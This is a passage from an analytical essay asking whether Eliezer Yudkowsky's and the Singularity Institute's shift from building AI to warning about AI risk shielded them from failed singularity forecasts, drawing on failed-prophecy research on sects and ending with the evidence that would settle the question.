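Balch and his colleagues use another idea, goal displacement, that fits the Institute better. It occurs when an organisation replaces its original aim with an easier one, often to survive. Jensen's followers began by preparing for nuclear war and ended up running committees, with officers and rules of procedure. The Institute set out to create an AI and ten years later was publishing papers, organising conferences and developing theory. Either organisation could have continued this way for decades without having to account for its original promise.

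Even in the sect, the researchers found no evidence that failed prophecies had led to the new committees. Former council members pointed to the death of Jensen's wife, which made him think about who would carry on his work, and to the need to keep people busy once they no longer cared about the dates. An organisation can shift towards easier goals for reasons that have little to do with embarrassment over failed predictions.

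The turn to AI risk could have protected the movement from failed dates without anyone intending it. Among the groups that discussed the singularity in 2000, those whose aims would not expire would be more likely to exist twenty years later, whatever their members' motives. Outsiders would then see a movement that seemed to have protected itself cleverly. This is the strongest version of the argument because it requires no dishonesty and does not conflict with the order of events.

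It is harder to show that the Institute ever used the shield. Nobody seems to have asked it in 2005 or 2010 why superintelligence had not arrived, and its 2011 plan did not mention the old targets. On 20 December 2005, eleven days before the first target year ended, the Institute opened the fundraising drive that Thiel backed. It was still planning to build an AI, and its donors do not seem to have minded the delay. The shield also did not stop Karnofsky from criticising the Institute in 2012, or Garfinkel from counting the missed targets against Yudkowsky in 2022.

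### What the turn cost

Supporters of Yudkowsky can reply that people do not usually choose an excuse that makes them give up so much. He had wanted since his teens to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, and he abandoned that aim. He also admitted that his early proposals, if they had worked at all, would have killed everyone. According to Melton, a group that reinterprets its prophecy only has to admit "a slight error in perception" and can keep everything else, whereas Yudkowsky admitted that his central goal had been wrong.

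Yudkowsky could also have blamed a lack of money, as Goertzel did. That would have been partly fair, since he had once tied his chances of meeting a 2005 date to funding of a hundred million dollars a year. It would have explained the delay without casting doubt on his ambition or judgement.

Critics can answer that Yudkowsky gave up less than it seems. He gave up speed, but in 2011 he still intended to write the program himself, which was the role he wanted. The admission was also flattering, since a proposal has to be nearly workable before it can be dangerous. The opponent in the 2007 discussion remembered an SL4 member, Michael Wilson, who had reproached himself in 2004 for "almost" destroying the world the previous Christmas by trying to write an AI. The opponent put the chance that an amateur could do this at zero. To his credit, Yudkowsky saw the same temptation in his own case and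 refused to describe himself as having almost destroyed the world.

His 2008 confession concerned morality and caution, not the failed forecasts his critics care about. He did not explain what had been wrong with his dates for AI until 2021, and he has left his nanotechnology forecast largely unexplained. So the confession does not rule out that the turn to AI risk shielded him from criticism of those forecasts.

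What Yudkowsky gave up by turning to AI risk is good evidence that he was sincere and did not invent the danger as an excuse. It is much weaker evidence about what purpose the turn served, because a sincere belief can be as useful to an organisation as an insincere one. His change of mind was very probably not a response to failed dates, but it probably made those dates easier to forget when they passed, though how much easier is unknown.

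### What evidence would settle it

Kelly could correct the story of Martin's group because the psychologists' private notes survived. Similar records from the Singularity Institute would help here, especially Yudkowsky's letters to his backers between 2000 and 2003. The idea that he saw the failure coming would be much more credible if the letters showed him admitting in 2002 that the project could not meet any of its dates, and only then beginning to insist on safety. It would almost certainly be wrong if they showed him still confident of finishing by 2010 while he was deciding not to proceed.

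The idea that the Institute used safety to excuse its failed dates needs evidence from later years. Letters to donors from 2005 to 2011 would show whether the Institute gave safety as the reason it had no AI, or whether donors raised the matter at all. Interviews with people who stopped giving, or who left the mailing lists after their own predicted dates passed, would add views that are missing from the accounts of those who stayed.

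The Institute's response to a real test of its warnings would also be informative. If someone built a superintelligence without regard to Friendliness, the world did not end, and Yudkowsky paid his 2008 bet, the warning would have proved to be an ordinary claim that events could refute. If he or his colleagues instead claimed that the machine was not a real superintelligence, or that the catastrophe had happened invisibly, they would be doing what Melton described.
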